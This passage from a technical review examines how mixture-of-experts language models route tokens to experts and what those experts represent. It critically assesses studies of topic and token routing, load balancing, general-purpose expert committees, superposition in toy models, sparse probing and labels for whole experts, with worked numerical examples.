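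The matrix with signals x, y and z shows how this can happen. One piece could read x + y and write 3s, while another reads y and writes a − 3s. When x and y are both 1, the pieces write 6s and a − 3s, which add up to the correct 3s + a. Both this version and the one with separate pieces for s and a need two pieces for code. The version with separate pieces has a shorter description only on inputs that contain y without x, where it needs one piece instead of two. If the data contain no such inputs, both versions have the same description length under these penalties, but removing the piece that writes 3s leaves a − 3s on code in the first version and a in the version with separate pieces.

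The largest language model that these studies decomposed as a whole has 67 million parameters, and none of their models is a mixture of experts (MoE). Applying the method to an MoE layer would face the same problem as training a crosscoder on two experts. A function that two experts share would appear as at least one piece in each. If the router never selected both experts for the same token, those pieces would never be active together, so grouping by joint activity would not combine them.

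## Explaining which inputs go to which expert

The experts in an MoE model are ready-made modules, and researchers can easily record which ones the router chose for each token and how much weight each received. Many claims about specialised experts are based on these records alone.

Such records show which inputs an expert receives but not what it does with them. An expert that runs on 30 per cent of the tokens in Python code and 10 per cent of the tokens elsewhere may handle indentation, function names, or something that occurs in all text but is more common in code. Two experts that never run on the same token may also do the same job, like the two groups of bracket neurons under duplication. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026), which describes experts as specialists in narrow tasks, therefore measures separately which tokens the router sends to an expert and which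 words the expert's output promotes.

Researchers have explained the router's choices by the subject of the text, by the token and its grammatical role, by the geometry of hidden states (the vectors the router reads), and by collections of unrelated fine-grained features. These explanations can be compatible. For instance, a router could choose experts by subject because the subject changes the hidden state.

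### Subject and token

To test for routing by subject, Lasy and colleagues ran about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile, a large text collection, through gpt-oss-20b. This model has 32 experts per layer and selects four for each token. For each expert E and each source of text u, such as ArXiv or GitHub, they computed the routing preference

p(u | E) / p(u).

If ArXiv supplies 10 per cent of all tokens and 25 per cent of an expert's tokens, the expert's preference for ArXiv is 2.5. An expert that runs on an eighth of all tokens can reach at most 8, if it runs on every token from that source. Some experts had strong preferences for GitHub or ArXiv, but most values were close to 1. The developers of Mixtral, an earlier MoE model, had found a similar pattern and concluded that routing follows syntax more than topic.

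This rules out a layer in which each source has its own few experts, but it is compatible with weaker preferences. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2026) compared nine kinds of text in six models. The neurons important to only one kind of text were spread over many experts, but for each kind the paper picked out the experts that held an unusually large share of them. On new text, the chosen experts received a larger share of the routing for their own kind of text than for the others. The difference ranged from 3.7 percentage points in Qwen1.5-MoE to 26.0 in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

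Part of this agreement arises because a neuron's importance score includes its expert's routing weight. When Zhou and colleagues corrected the scores for how often each expert ran, the typical correlation between neurons and routing fell from 0.37–0.67 to 0.16–0.38. It stayed positive in every model, so experts seem to have real but partial preferences for kinds of text.

To test the token account, Lasy and colleagues compared several ways of predicting whether the router in gpt-oss-20b would select a given expert. The table gives F1 scores averaged over experts. Always predicting yes would score about 0.22.

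| Basis of the prediction | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current token | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Current and previous token | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 128 most active residual-stream dimensions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 128 active SAE latents | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

In layer 4, two tokens predict routing almost as well as the SAE latents do. By layer 12, the latents predict it twice as well as the tokens do. Layer 16 doesn't follow this trend, probably because the SAE reconstructs the activations worst there.

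In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) saw the same shift with a single word. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, "apple" went to mostly the same experts in an everyday sentence and in a sentence about programming, but the overlap shrank in later layers. The token account therefore describes early layers better than late ones. An earlier study of the OpenMoE models had found that routing barely depended on context, which Wang et al. attribute to insufficient training.

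### Why similar hidden states reach similar experts

If P is the router's matrix, the expert scores for a hidden state h are Ph. For two hidden states, the scores differ by P(h₁ − h₂), and so

‖Ph₁ − Ph₂‖ ≤ ‖P‖ ‖h₁ − h₂‖,

where ‖P‖ is the most that P can stretch any vector. If the hidden states are close together, the scores must be too. This bound is loose, because P may stretch most in directions along which real hidden states hardly vary. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tighten it by using Π, the projection onto the main directions of variation in the data:

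‖Ph₁ − Ph₂‖ ≤ ‖PΠ‖ ‖Π(h₁ − h₂)‖ + ‖P(I − Π)(h₁ − h₂)‖.

The last term is small when a few directions account for most of the variation.

Similar scores don't imply similar hidden states. A router that scores one expert by the first coordinate and another by the second gives (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 9) the same scores, although the vectors are far apart. In token pairs from five MoE models, similar hidden states had similar scores, but dissimilar ones sometimes did too. These results support the claim in the paper's abstract that similar hidden states are sufficient for similar expert use, but not its claim that they are necessary. Even the first claim is supported only for the scores, not for the final choice of experts, since a tiny change can reverse the order of two experts with scores of 1.00 and 0.99.

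Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found the same relationship when they compared 100 web texts with 100 mathematical ones. Sequences with similar average hidden states used similar experts, and pairs from different collections tended to have less similar hidden states. Experts can therefore appear to specialise in a subject simply because texts on that subject have similar hidden states.

The router's only input is the hidden state, so the claim that routing depends on the hidden state is hard to dispute. For the same reason, the claim explains little until someone can say what the hidden states represent and which of their directions the router uses. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick accept this and conclude that expert specialisation is at least as hard to understand as the hidden states.

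### How load balancing changes the router

Training can determine which directions the router ignores. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick write each hidden state as h = μ + ξ, where μ is common to all tokens and ξ distinguishes one token from another. Suppose a layer sends each token to one of two experts. μ contributes scores of (3, 0), and ξ adds (0.5, −0.5) for half the tokens and (−0.5, 0.5) for the rest. The totals are (3.5, −0.5) and (2.5, 0.5), so the first expert receives every token.

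Load balancing penalises this outcome. If training changes P so that the common part contributes 1.5 to both experts, the totals become (2, 1) and (1, 2), and each expert receives half the tokens. Assuming the scores are small, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove that if a router is close to the minimum of a simplified load-balancing loss, the common part must add nearly the same amount to every expert's score. This leaves the choice of expert unchanged.

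In gpt-oss-20b, whose training included a load-balancing loss, hidden states became more alike in deeper layers, but the router gave less weight to their common direction and its scores stayed diverse. Trinity-Mini, whose developers balanced the experts without such a loss, showed no sign of its router reducing that weight. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the developers also trained Trinity-Mini with a different optimiser, and its hidden states did not become more alike with depth, so its router had less to suppress.

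The theorem also suggests how load balancing could weaken specialisation by subject. If a batch contains only mathematics, "this is mathematics" belongs to the common part, and balancing the experts within that batch pushes the router to ignore it. A large and varied batch doesn't create this pressure, because the subject then distinguishes some tokens from others. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest this may explain why, in earlier work, models lost their specialisation by subject when training balanced the experts over small batches, but they did not train models to test it.

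### Different solutions to the same problem

If routing followed the content of a text, two solutions to the same mathematical problem should use many of the same experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tested this with solutions that 60 language models wrote to 30 competition problems, recording which experts each solution activated in three MoE models. For each solution, they listed the smallest set of experts that together accounted for 80 per cent of the routing. They then measured the overlap between the lists with the Jaccard index.

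Solutions to the same problem by different models overlapped by about 60 per cent. This was no higher than the overlap between one model's solutions to different problems, and well below the overlap between two solutions by one model to the same problem. Which model wrote a solution evidently affects routing about as much as which problem it solves.

The problem may still matter, which could be tested by comparing these figures with those for pairs that differ in both writer and problem. The result can't show whether routing depends on broad subject, because every text was competition mathematics. The 60 per cent figure is also hard to judge without a chance level. If each list contained half the experts in a layer, two random lists would have a Jaccard index of about 0.33.

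Routing also depends on whether a model is processing a prompt or generating an answer. In its later layers, gpt-oss-20b used nearly identical experts to process an exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. As it answered the question, its expert use moved away from that for the passage. In a related test, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick kept only the 12 experts used most on a single handwritten paragraph. Doing this in the last two layers barely affected predictions on prompts but harmed predictions on answers much more.

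They suspect that this model's last layers prepare the standard opening of its reply, which is the same for almost any prompt. ERNIE-4.5-21B, a model without reasoning training, did not show a comparable collapse. A researcher who records routing only on prompts may therefore find the same experts for every subject, even though the subject affects routing once the model starts writing.

### Experts that are active in every domain

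Two 2026 audits nevertheless interpret such experts as generalists. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, which the researchers grouped into nine domains. In each layer and domain, they ranked the experts by average routing weight. To qualify for a layer's "standing committee", an expert had to rank in the top k in more than 80 per cent of domains, where k is the number of experts selected per token. The committee consists of the qualifying experts with the best combinations of high and steady rank.

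The committees had one to five members and received 14 to 71 per cent of the routing weight. The average Jaccard index between two domains' top-k sets was about 0.87 in all three models.

The committee with the highest share of the weight had four experts and received 70.5 per cent. That is close to what an even split would produce, because DeepSeek-V2-Lite selects six experts per token, and four experts that it always selected would receive two-thirds of the weight. The share is therefore less striking than it looks, but the recurrence of the same experts across domains still needs explaining.

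One possible reason is that the audit, by default, recorded routing only at the last token of each question. If every prompt ended with the same word or punctuation mark, the router would have received similar hidden states whatever the subject. A test on web text in ten languages, which has no fixed ending, partly addresses this. DeepSeek-V2-Lite again had small committees, but mostly with different members. Wang, Xu and colleagues list committees on both datasets for 14 layers. The two committees share no members in six of those layers and exactly one in the other eight. Random committees would share only about one expert across all 14 layers, but the eight shared experts are still just a quarter of the 32 committee members on MMLU. Most committee membership therefore seems to depend on the language or format of the text.

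Wang, Xu and colleagues also looked at which tokens went to the committees. Words such as "the", "in", "which" and "suppose" reached the same members across domains, while technical terms went to many different experts. They conclude that the committee handles syntax and reasoning, and other experts handle subject knowledge. But they counted a token only if it repeatedly activated an expert in at least three domains, which a chemical symbol that occurs mainly in chemistry can hardly do. Receiving the word "suppose" also doesn't show that an expert takes part in reasoning.

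Removing the committee from an early, middle or late layer cut DeepSeek-V2-Lite's accuracy from 39 per cent to 12, 9 or 3 per cent, respectively. The share of questions without an answer rose from 3 per cent to between 36 and 38 per cent. Even among the questions it answered, the damaged model was right on only 5 to 19 per cent, less than the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. This looks more like a general breakdown of the output than the loss of one skill. Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically compare removing the committee with removing random experts or others that run equally often.

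Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, found a similar division in Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen-MoE. On emotion recognition, MMLU and school mathematics, general experts accounted for most activations, while experts with a strong preference for one domain accounted for only a small fraction. Even so, in DeepSeek-MoE, raising the router scores of the emotion experts increased accuracy on emotion recognition from 60.8 to 62.4 per cent, and lowering them reduced it to 55.6. Hu and colleagues say that overlap between domains is natural when datasets share linguistic or task structure.

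Shared syntax and format can explain much of the audits' evidence. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick likewise suggest that committees reflect information common to the hidden states, which could come from the datasets' shared syntax or from the model's internal computation. The neuron comparisons by Zhou and colleagues suggest that syntax is only part of the explanation. Tokens common to all domains caused some of the overlap between domains, but most of the difference between domains remained on those tokens.

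Load balancing should work against committees, because it weakens the effect of whatever the hidden states have in common. But committees can still appear on a particular test, since an expert can run on every question in that test and still receive an average share of the training data. Wang, Xu and colleagues suggest that load balancing may hold models back by opposing a natural concentration of work. They examined only finished models, and testing the suggestion would require training models with different amounts of balancing.

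### Experts as collections of unrelated features

An expert that is active in every domain could be doing one general job or many unrelated ones. The second case would be packing at the level of experts. Lasy and colleagues argue that experts usually do many unrelated jobs. Text contains far more fine-grained categories than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle several. Under what they call the domain specialisation hypothesis, an expert's categories are related, such as anatomy and diseases. Under the superposed specialisation hypothesis, the categories are mostly unrelated. For example, one expert they studied responds to both medical conditions and electronic components.

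They give two reasons to expect unrelated categories in the same expert. The first is interference from superposition. Medical conditions and electronic components seldom occur together, so they can share an expert's neurons with little error, whereas related features would interfere with each other more often. However, this argument is only about interference. Related features may also need similar processing, which would be a reason to keep them in one expert.

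The second reason is load balancing. A single text usually has one subject, so a small batch covers few subjects, but the load-balancing loss pushes the router to spread the batch's tokens over all the experts. Over many batches, each expert therefore receives tokens from unrelated subjects. This argument fits OLMoE less well, because its training batches had 4 million tokens and probably covered many subjects. It would apply to OLMoE only if training balanced the experts within smaller parts of each batch.

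To test the hypotheses, Lasy and colleagues looked for the SAE latents that most influence the selection of each expert. They define expert i's margin as

mᵢ = rᵢ − τᵢ,

where rᵢ is its score and τᵢ is the k-th highest score among the other experts. With scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and k = 2, the second expert has a margin of 1 − 0 = 1 and runs, while the third has a margin of 0 − 1 = −1 and doesn't. Using gradients, the researchers estimated how much each latent raised an expert's margin, and favoured latents that did so mainly on tokens the expert received. A language model then described each latent from the texts that activated it most, and an algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning.

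For each expert, they counted the clusters that contained its top 20 latents. The average was 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. An expert that covers a single coherent domain should score 1, and assigning latents at random to 50 equal clusters would give an average of 50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰), or about 16.6. On this scale, the experts are about a third of the way from random assignment to a single domain.

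Both ends of the scale are debatable. A count of 1 is a very strict prediction, because with 50 clusters a coherent domain such as medicine could easily occupy several. The random figure would be lower if the clusters were unequal in size. For example, if five clusters held half the latents and the other 45 shared the rest equally, a random set of 20 would occupy about 13.4 clusters. Shuffling the actual latents among the experts would give a better baseline. The result is evidence against each expert having one narrow subject, but it doesn't show how much of the spread is across neighbouring topics.

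The selection of latents adds another uncertainty, because Lasy and colleagues assigned each latent to at most one expert. This helps to tell the experts apart but hides every feature they share. Since gpt-oss-20b selects four experts for each token, a latent that influences the router may well promote the selection of several at once. The rule could even make experts look more mixed than they are. If two experts both handle medical text, one expert's best medical latents may be assigned to the other and replaced by weaker, unrelated ones.

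Faults in the SAE also affect the clusters. Suppose two latents each combine a shared part with a private part, like the entries s + a and s + b in the earlier example. If their descriptions mention only the private parts, the latents will end up in different clusters even though the router responds to the shared part.

Lasy and colleagues also tested whether a collection of features explains routing better than simpler evidence. Their method, RouterInterp, takes 45 latents per expert and collects passages in which each latent is active, some where the router selected the expert and some where it did not. One language model uses these passages to write a description of the expert. Another uses the description to predict whether the expert was active in new passages. The expert was active in 15 per cent of the new passages, so always answering yes would give an F1 score of 0.26.

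RouterInterp scored 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.30 for a list of the tokens that most often accompany each expert. On OLMoE, the scores were 0.60 and 0.34. The SAE latents added only about 0.07 of the 0.19 gain on gpt-oss-20b, since a language model scored 0.42 without them, whether it summarised the frequent token pairs or whole passages.

A score of 0.49 also leaves much of the routing unexplained. In the version with sparser SAEs, which scored about the same, 47 per cent of the positive predictions were correct, and they covered 64 per cent of the actual cases. The results support the view that experts receive many kinds of input, but they don't show why those inputs are sent to the same expert. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether a router groups tokens that have similar features or tokens that need similar processing. Answering this would require measuring what each expert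 does to its inputs.

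## Measuring what an expert represents

An expert's weights and outputs are better evidence of what it does than a list of the tokens it receives. The weights and outputs are easiest to interpret in a toy model, where the researcher chooses the features.

### Interference in a toy model

Chaudhari and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of n numbers into m dimensions and then rebuild it. Each number is the strength of one feature, which is zero on most inputs and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The dense version computes

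x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction of feature i. In the MoE version, each expert has its own W and b, and a router picks k experts for each input.

The norm ‖Wᵢ‖ is about 1 if the model stores feature i and 0 if it ignores it. The product Wᵢ · Wⱼ measures the interference between two features. Feature dimensionality combines the two:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

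where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. The result is the fraction of a dimension that the feature has to itself. For the three directions at 120 degrees in the superposition example, Dᵢ is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.67, and the three values add up to the two available dimensions. The number of features per dimension is the sum of the squared norms divided by m, here 3/2 = 1.5. Any value above 1 means superposition. For an MoE model, the formula becomes

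(1/k) Σₑ pₑ ‖Wᵉ‖² / m,

where ‖Wᵉ‖² is the sum of squared norms in expert e and pₑ is how often the router uses that expert.

In one comparison, the input had 20 features of decreasing importance. A dense model with six dimensions stored about ten of them, and an MoE model with three experts of two dimensions each stored about eight. Any two features stored in the dense model could interfere. The MoE model ran only one expert per input, so no output combined directions from different experts, and features in different experts could not interfere. When the model runs two experts per input (k = 2), it adds their reconstructions, so errors from both reach the output.

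The MoE model avoids interference but leaves features out. When A and B occur together, the router selects only one expert, which reconstructs its own feature and misses the other. In a larger test with 100 features and 20 dimensions in total, the dense model had lower reconstruction loss at every level of feature sparsity, by about 0.03 to 0.08. The gap shrank as the number of experts grew. The dense model also had the advantage of more computation per input, using all 20 dimensions while the MoE models used four or five.

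Features per dimension fell as the number of experts rose from 4 to 10 to 20. Chaudhari and colleagues attribute lower superposition to sparser routing, but the ratio of active to total experts barely changed in this test (0.25, 0.2 and 0.25). The trend therefore reflects more and smaller experts. The measurements are also somewhat uncertain because the paper defines pₑ both as the probability of using an expert and as the expert's average routing weight. The probabilities add up to k and the weights to 1, so using the weights would divide the result by k twice. This would not affect the model with 4 experts (k = 1) but would lower the values for the other two (k = 2 and 5). Their experiments with two or three features do vary routing sparsity, and in those the experts mostly showed less superposition than the dense model.

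### Copies of a feature in several experts

A model can avoid missing features by storing the same feature in more than one expert. Chaudhari and colleagues trained three networks, each with two features and three one-dimensional experts, that differed only in the router's starting weights. The loss was 0.08 when one expert received every input, 0.04 when two experts shared the inputs, and 0.025 when all three did. In the network with the lowest loss, one expert handled inputs with only feature 1, another those with only feature 2, and the third those with both. The third expert can rebuild its inputs only by representing features that the other two already store.

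The same idea works for any number of features. If no input contains more than *a* features, a model with one expert for every set of *a* features needs no superposition. With 20 features and *a* = 2, that takes 190 experts, and each feature appears in 19 of them. Features can therefore interfere little within each expert even when many experts duplicate them. Adding up feature dimensionality over all the experts doesn't reveal the duplication, because the sum counts every copy separately.

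Specialisation in the toy model also depended on how training began. Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 models with ten experts each and looked for features that an expert represented with little interference. After an ordinary random start, 461 of the 1,000 experts had no such feature and 387 had exactly one. The router used those 387 experts on 10 per cent of all inputs and on 67 per cent of inputs that contained only their feature. The 67 per cent figure rose to 100 per cent when the researchers instead assigned each expert a set of features at the start.

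### Probing single neurons

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee tested whether the advantage extends to real language models. They compared neurons in six dense and six MoE models, whereas the crosscoder comparison of dense and MoE models covered only whole layers. Their method, k-sparse probing, measures how well a simple classifier can detect a concept from k neurons. (This k has nothing to do with the number of experts per token.)

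They used 58 concepts, among them parts of speech, positions inside LaTeX formulas, elements of program code and surface properties such as "contains a digit". For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half with the concept and half without. They then ranked the neurons by

aⱼ = |average of hⱼ with the concept − average of hⱼ without it|,

where hⱼ is the activation of neuron j. They trained a classifier on the top k neurons, for k from 1 to 64, and calculated its F1 score on held-out tokens.

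With a single neuron, the MoE models often came close to their best score, while the dense models did much worse. The gap narrowed as k grew. MoE models with sparser routing also tended to score higher. Mixtral, which selects 2 of 8 experts, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which selects 8 of 128. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing makes neurons less polysemantic.

A one-neuron probe tests a different property from the one in the toy model. Chaudhari and colleagues call a feature monosemantic if it has little interference, even if its direction doesn't line up with a neuron. Two perpendicular features spread over two neurons, as in the example with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), have no interference but would do badly in a one-neuron probe. The probing result is therefore consistent with the toy model but doesn't directly confirm it.

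### Filtered tokens and the best of 6,144 experts

Herbst and colleagues probed each expert only on the tokens that the router had sent to it, to measure the representation inside the expert. They acknowledge that the router has already done some of the sorting, all of which a dense layer has to do itself. Suppose a neuron in one expert detects verbs perfectly, but the router sends half of all verbs to other experts. The neuron's F1 score is 1 on the expert's own tokens, but on all tokens its recall is 0.5 and its F1 score is 0.67.

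The filter can also change the proportion of tokens that have the concept. If that proportion is p, a classifier that always predicts yes has an F1 score of 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.67 for a balanced sample and 0.95 when p is 0.9. Herbst and colleagues balanced the tokens before filtering them. Unless they rebalanced them afterwards, an expert that receives mostly verbs would score well on "verb" even if its neurons carried no information about verbs. Sparser routing allows more unbalanced samples, so this imbalance could also produce the trend with routing sparsity.

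For each concept, they reported the best of 36 layers in the dense model Qwen3-4B and the best of 6,144 experts across all layers of the MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B. If random error had a standard deviation of 0.03, the best of 36 equally good layers would exceed its true score by about 0.06 on average, and the best of 6,144 equally good experts by about 0.11. The experts' scores are also noisier, because with even routing each expert would receive only about 310 of the 5,000 tokens, leaving about 80 for the final test. Testing on held-out tokens doesn't remove this bias if the scores on those tokens are also used to pick the best expert.

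Total size cannot be the explanation, because OLMoE-1B-7B, which has 7 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion per token, clearly outperformed the dense OLMo-7B from the same model family. However, OLMoE divides its parameters into about 1.05 million expert neurons, compared with 0.35 million MLP neurons in OLMo-7B, so it has three times as many chances to contain a neuron that matches a given concept. The trend with routing sparsity is also confounded, because Mixtral's experts have 14,336 neurons each, compared with 768 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and Mixtral was the only model the researchers ran at reduced numerical precision.

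The advantage may still be real. A fairer test would divide each dense layer into expert-sized groups of neurons, filter the tokens for each group in a comparable way, and choose the best group. Even then, a high score would show only that the model has one clean neuron for a concept, which doesn't mean its typical neuron is clean.

### Labels for whole experts

From these results, Herbst and colleagues argue that whole experts are simple enough to describe in a sentence. To label an expert, they looked for tokens where it changed the residual stream most, measured by gᵢ(x)‖Eᵢ(x)‖, the routing weight times the length of the expert's output. They gave a language model 20 of the strongest examples, along with the next tokens that the expert's output promoted most. They found these promoted tokens with the logit lens, which multiplies an internal vector by the model's output matrix.

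Many of the labels describe a narrow operation. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX formulas, another completes chemical suffixes, and a third completes rules jargon from role-playing games. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialize in fine-grained tasks rather than in broad subjects such as biology or in types of token.

They had another language model use the labels to decide which of 20 new examples belonged to an expert. Ten did, all taken from the tokens with the strongest outputs. Most labels scored above 0.8, but Lasy and colleagues point out that always answering yes would score 0.67. They retested the labelling method on any text that the router sent to the expert, with 15 per cent positive examples and a stricter definition of a match. The scores fell to 0.38 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 for OLMoE, not far above the 0.26 for always answering yes. For 19 per cent of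 the OLMoE experts, the labels were so narrow that they scored zero.

Herbst and colleagues report failure cases that show how this can happen. One expert was labelled as completing common abbreviations because "i.e." appeared in 11 of the 20 examples. It also completed "Answers" and "jungle", as well as file paths and web addresses. Every match predicted from the label was correct, but these matches covered only 30 per cent of the positive examples.

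To check whether the labels predict what an expert does, Herbst and colleagues chose 30 OLMoE experts and wrote sentences in which each one should promote a particular word. In most cases, the expert ranked in the top eight of its layer's 64 experts by direct contribution to that word. Since OLMoE selects only eight experts per token, random routing would achieve this at most 12.5 per cent of the time, so the labels predict when these experts are active. The control is less convincing, because the router left the expert out 80 per cent of the time on sentences written for other experts, compared with 87.5 per cent under random routing. The researchers call this evidence causal, although they measured contributions without removing anything.

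Herbst and colleagues also tested specialisation without labels by grouping OLMoE's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measuring how far the words each expert promotes differ from the layer's average. They used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. In late layers, the divergence was much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which they interpret as evidence that experts perform narrow tasks.

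An expert that performs many unrelated tasks could produce the same pattern. Suppose a layer promotes 100 narrow clusters equally often, ten from each of ten broad clusters.

| What the expert promotes | Score with 10 broad clusters | Score with 100 narrow clusters |
|---|---|---|
| One narrow cluster | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| All of one broad cluster | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| One narrow cluster from each broad one | 0 | 0.76 |

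The two scores differ most for the expert whose clusters have nothing in common. Real clusters are less distinct, and one operation may promote words from several of them. The test is therefore good evidence against experts representing broad subjects, but it doesn't show that an expert has only one task.

### The neurons that matter in each domain

If experts are mixtures, their neurons may be better organised than the experts themselves. Zhou and colleagues therefore scored every neuron in six MoE models by how much it adds to the residual stream on a given kind of text:

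I = √(Σₜ [p(t) a(t)]²) × ‖w‖.

Here p(t) is the routing weight of the neuron's expert on token t (zero if the router doesn't select that expert), a(t) is the neuron's activation, and w is its output vector. Suppose a neuron has an output vector of length 2 and activations of 3 and 4 on two tokens, with a routing weight of 0.5 on both. Its score is √(1.5² + 2²) × 2 = 5.

One study collected nine groups of text from five areas (chat, code, mathematics, medicine and Chinese). Every area except code had one group of free text and one of multiple-choice questions. For each group, the study selected the top 6.25 per cent of neurons in every layer. Two samples from the same group shared 58 to 74 per cent of these neurons, depending on the model, while samples from different groups shared 15 to 24 per cent. The overlap within a group provides a same-task ceiling, which many overlap studies lack.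 The overlap between different groups is only 17 to 26 per cent of the way from chance (6.25 per cent) to that ceiling.

The groups differ in format as well as subject. Averaged over several selection thresholds, free text and multiple-choice questions from the same area shared 35 per cent of their neurons, compared with more than 60 per cent for two samples in the same format. The paper's domains therefore partly reflect format. When Zhou and colleagues compared only groups with the same format, the gap between same-group and cross-group overlap was still at least 40 percentage points.

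Some of the agreement between two samples could arise simply because the router sends both to the same experts. To measure this, Zhou and colleagues calculated the overlap to expect if each expert contributed as many neurons as it really did, but at random:

expected overlap = (1/K) Σₑ cₑ c′ₑ / N.

Here cₑ and c′ₑ are the numbers of neurons selected from expert e in the two samples, N is the number of neurons per expert, and K is the total selected in each sample. If there are two experts with 100 neurons each, and both samples select 40 neurons from the first and 10 from the second, the expected overlap is (16 + 1)/50 = 34 per cent, compared with 25 per cent if we ignore the experts.

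They also worked out how much two domains would share if each expert ranked its neurons in the same order for every domain. Domains would then differ only in how many neurons came from each expert. The table gives both calculations for two of the models.

| Overlap | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen1.5-MoE |
|---|---|---|
| Same domain, observed | 66.1% | 57.8% |
| Same domain, expected from the counts per expert | 37.7% | 17.7% |
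| Different domains, observed | 16.3% | 15.2% |
| Different domains, if each expert had a fixed ranking | 28.9% | 48.5% |

The choice of experts alone could account for more than half of the same-domain overlap in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but less than a third in Qwen1.5-MoE. In both models, different domains share fewer neurons than a fixed ranking would produce, which suggests that the domain changes which neurons matter inside an expert. Sampling noise explains part of this shortfall, because even two samples from one domain don't match perfectly. Multiplying the last row by the same-domain overlap roughly corrects for this noise and lowers the row's values to about 19 and 28 per cent. After this correction, the effect is still large in Qwen1.5-MoE but small in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

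To test whether domains concentrate in different experts, Zhou and colleagues looked at exclusive neurons, those selected for only one of the nine groups. They divided a domain's share of an expert's exclusive neurons by its share of the layer's exclusive neurons. If mathematics has 10 per cent of the layer's exclusive neurons but 30 per cent of one expert's, the ratio is 3. They called an expert enriched for a domain if the ratio was reliably above 1. For the average domain, 13 to 23 per cent of experts were enriched, and these held 66 to 83 per cent of that domain's exclusive neurons.

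This concentration is partly a result of the definition, because enriched experts are defined as having many exclusive neurons. Exclusive neurons are also only 28 to 40 per cent of a domain's selected neurons, and the rule leaves out any medical neuron that matters in both free text and multiple-choice questions. The correlation with routing on new text is more independent evidence, and it weakens but stays positive after correcting for how often each expert runs. After the same correction, a gap of 27 to 40 points remains between same-domain and cross-domain overlap, so frequent use isn't the main reason domains have different neurons.

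Checkpoints from OLMoE's training give another reason to look inside experts. The ranking of neurons changed more from one checkpoint to the next than the ranking of experts did, even when the routing hardly changed. By the end of pre-training, the neuron ranking had a correlation of only 0.34 with the ranking at the first checkpoint. An expert can therefore keep receiving much the same share of tokens while its highest-ranked neurons change.

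The importance score measures how much a neuron writes, not what it represents. In the bracket example under duplication, it would pick out two sets of domain-specific neurons, even though both sets compute the same feature.

### One expert in place of six

The case for explaining an MoE layer through single experts would be stronger if one expert accounted for most of the layer's output on each token. In *MoE Lens*, Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2025) tested this on DeepSeekMoE, which has 64 routed experts per layer and selects six for each token. They compared the hidden state after adding only the output of the expert with the highest routing weight to the hidden state after adding the outputs of all six. The cosine similarity was as high as 0.95 in some layers.

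However, both hidden states include the residual stream, which can make them similar whatever the experts do. Suppose the stream has length 10, the top expert adds a vector of length 2, the other five together add a vector of length 3, and all three vectors are perpendicular to one another. The two states are then (10, 2, 0) and (10, 2, 3), with a cosine similarity of 0.96. The experts' contributions alone, (2, 0) and (2, 3), have a similarity of 0.55. With no experts, the state would be (10, 0, 0), and its similarity to the full state would still be 0.94.

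The effect on predictions is more informative. When the model used one routed expert instead of six, its perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, rose by only about 5 per cent. Removing the top expert as well, leaving no routed experts, would show how much of the remaining performance comes from it and how much from the rest of the model, including the two shared experts that process every token. The top expert varies from token to token, so an expert that seldom ranks first may still be essential for some inputs.

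### One task or many unrelated features

Herbst and colleagues describe an expert as a specialist in a narrow task, while Lasy and colleagues describe it as a collection of mostly unrelated features. Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different tokens. Herbst and colleagues label an expert from the tokens on which its output is largest, whereas RouterInterp explains why the router selects the expert. Both descriptions would be accurate for an expert that runs on medical terms, electronic components and LaTeX but produces a large output only when it closes a LaTeX bracket.

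They also differ in whether they describe inputs or operations. An expert that completes fixed expressions performs one operation, but the expressions may come from law, cooking and programming, so its inputs would look unrelated if sorted by meaning. Lasy and colleagues allow for this by suggesting that routers may group tokens by the processing they need, though they expect a single expert to perform several separate operations.

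Herbst and colleagues infer that an expert is coherent because most of its neurons represent one concept each and the router sends it related inputs. But an expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B has 768 neurons, which could each represent one concept even if all 768 concepts were unrelated. The inference therefore depends on the inputs being related, which Lasy and colleagues dispute. They make a similar point about the toy model, which measures interference in an expert's weights and so is compatible with a router that selects the expert for unrelated reasons. The toy model also can't show which features belong together, because its features are independent, so none are more closely related than others.

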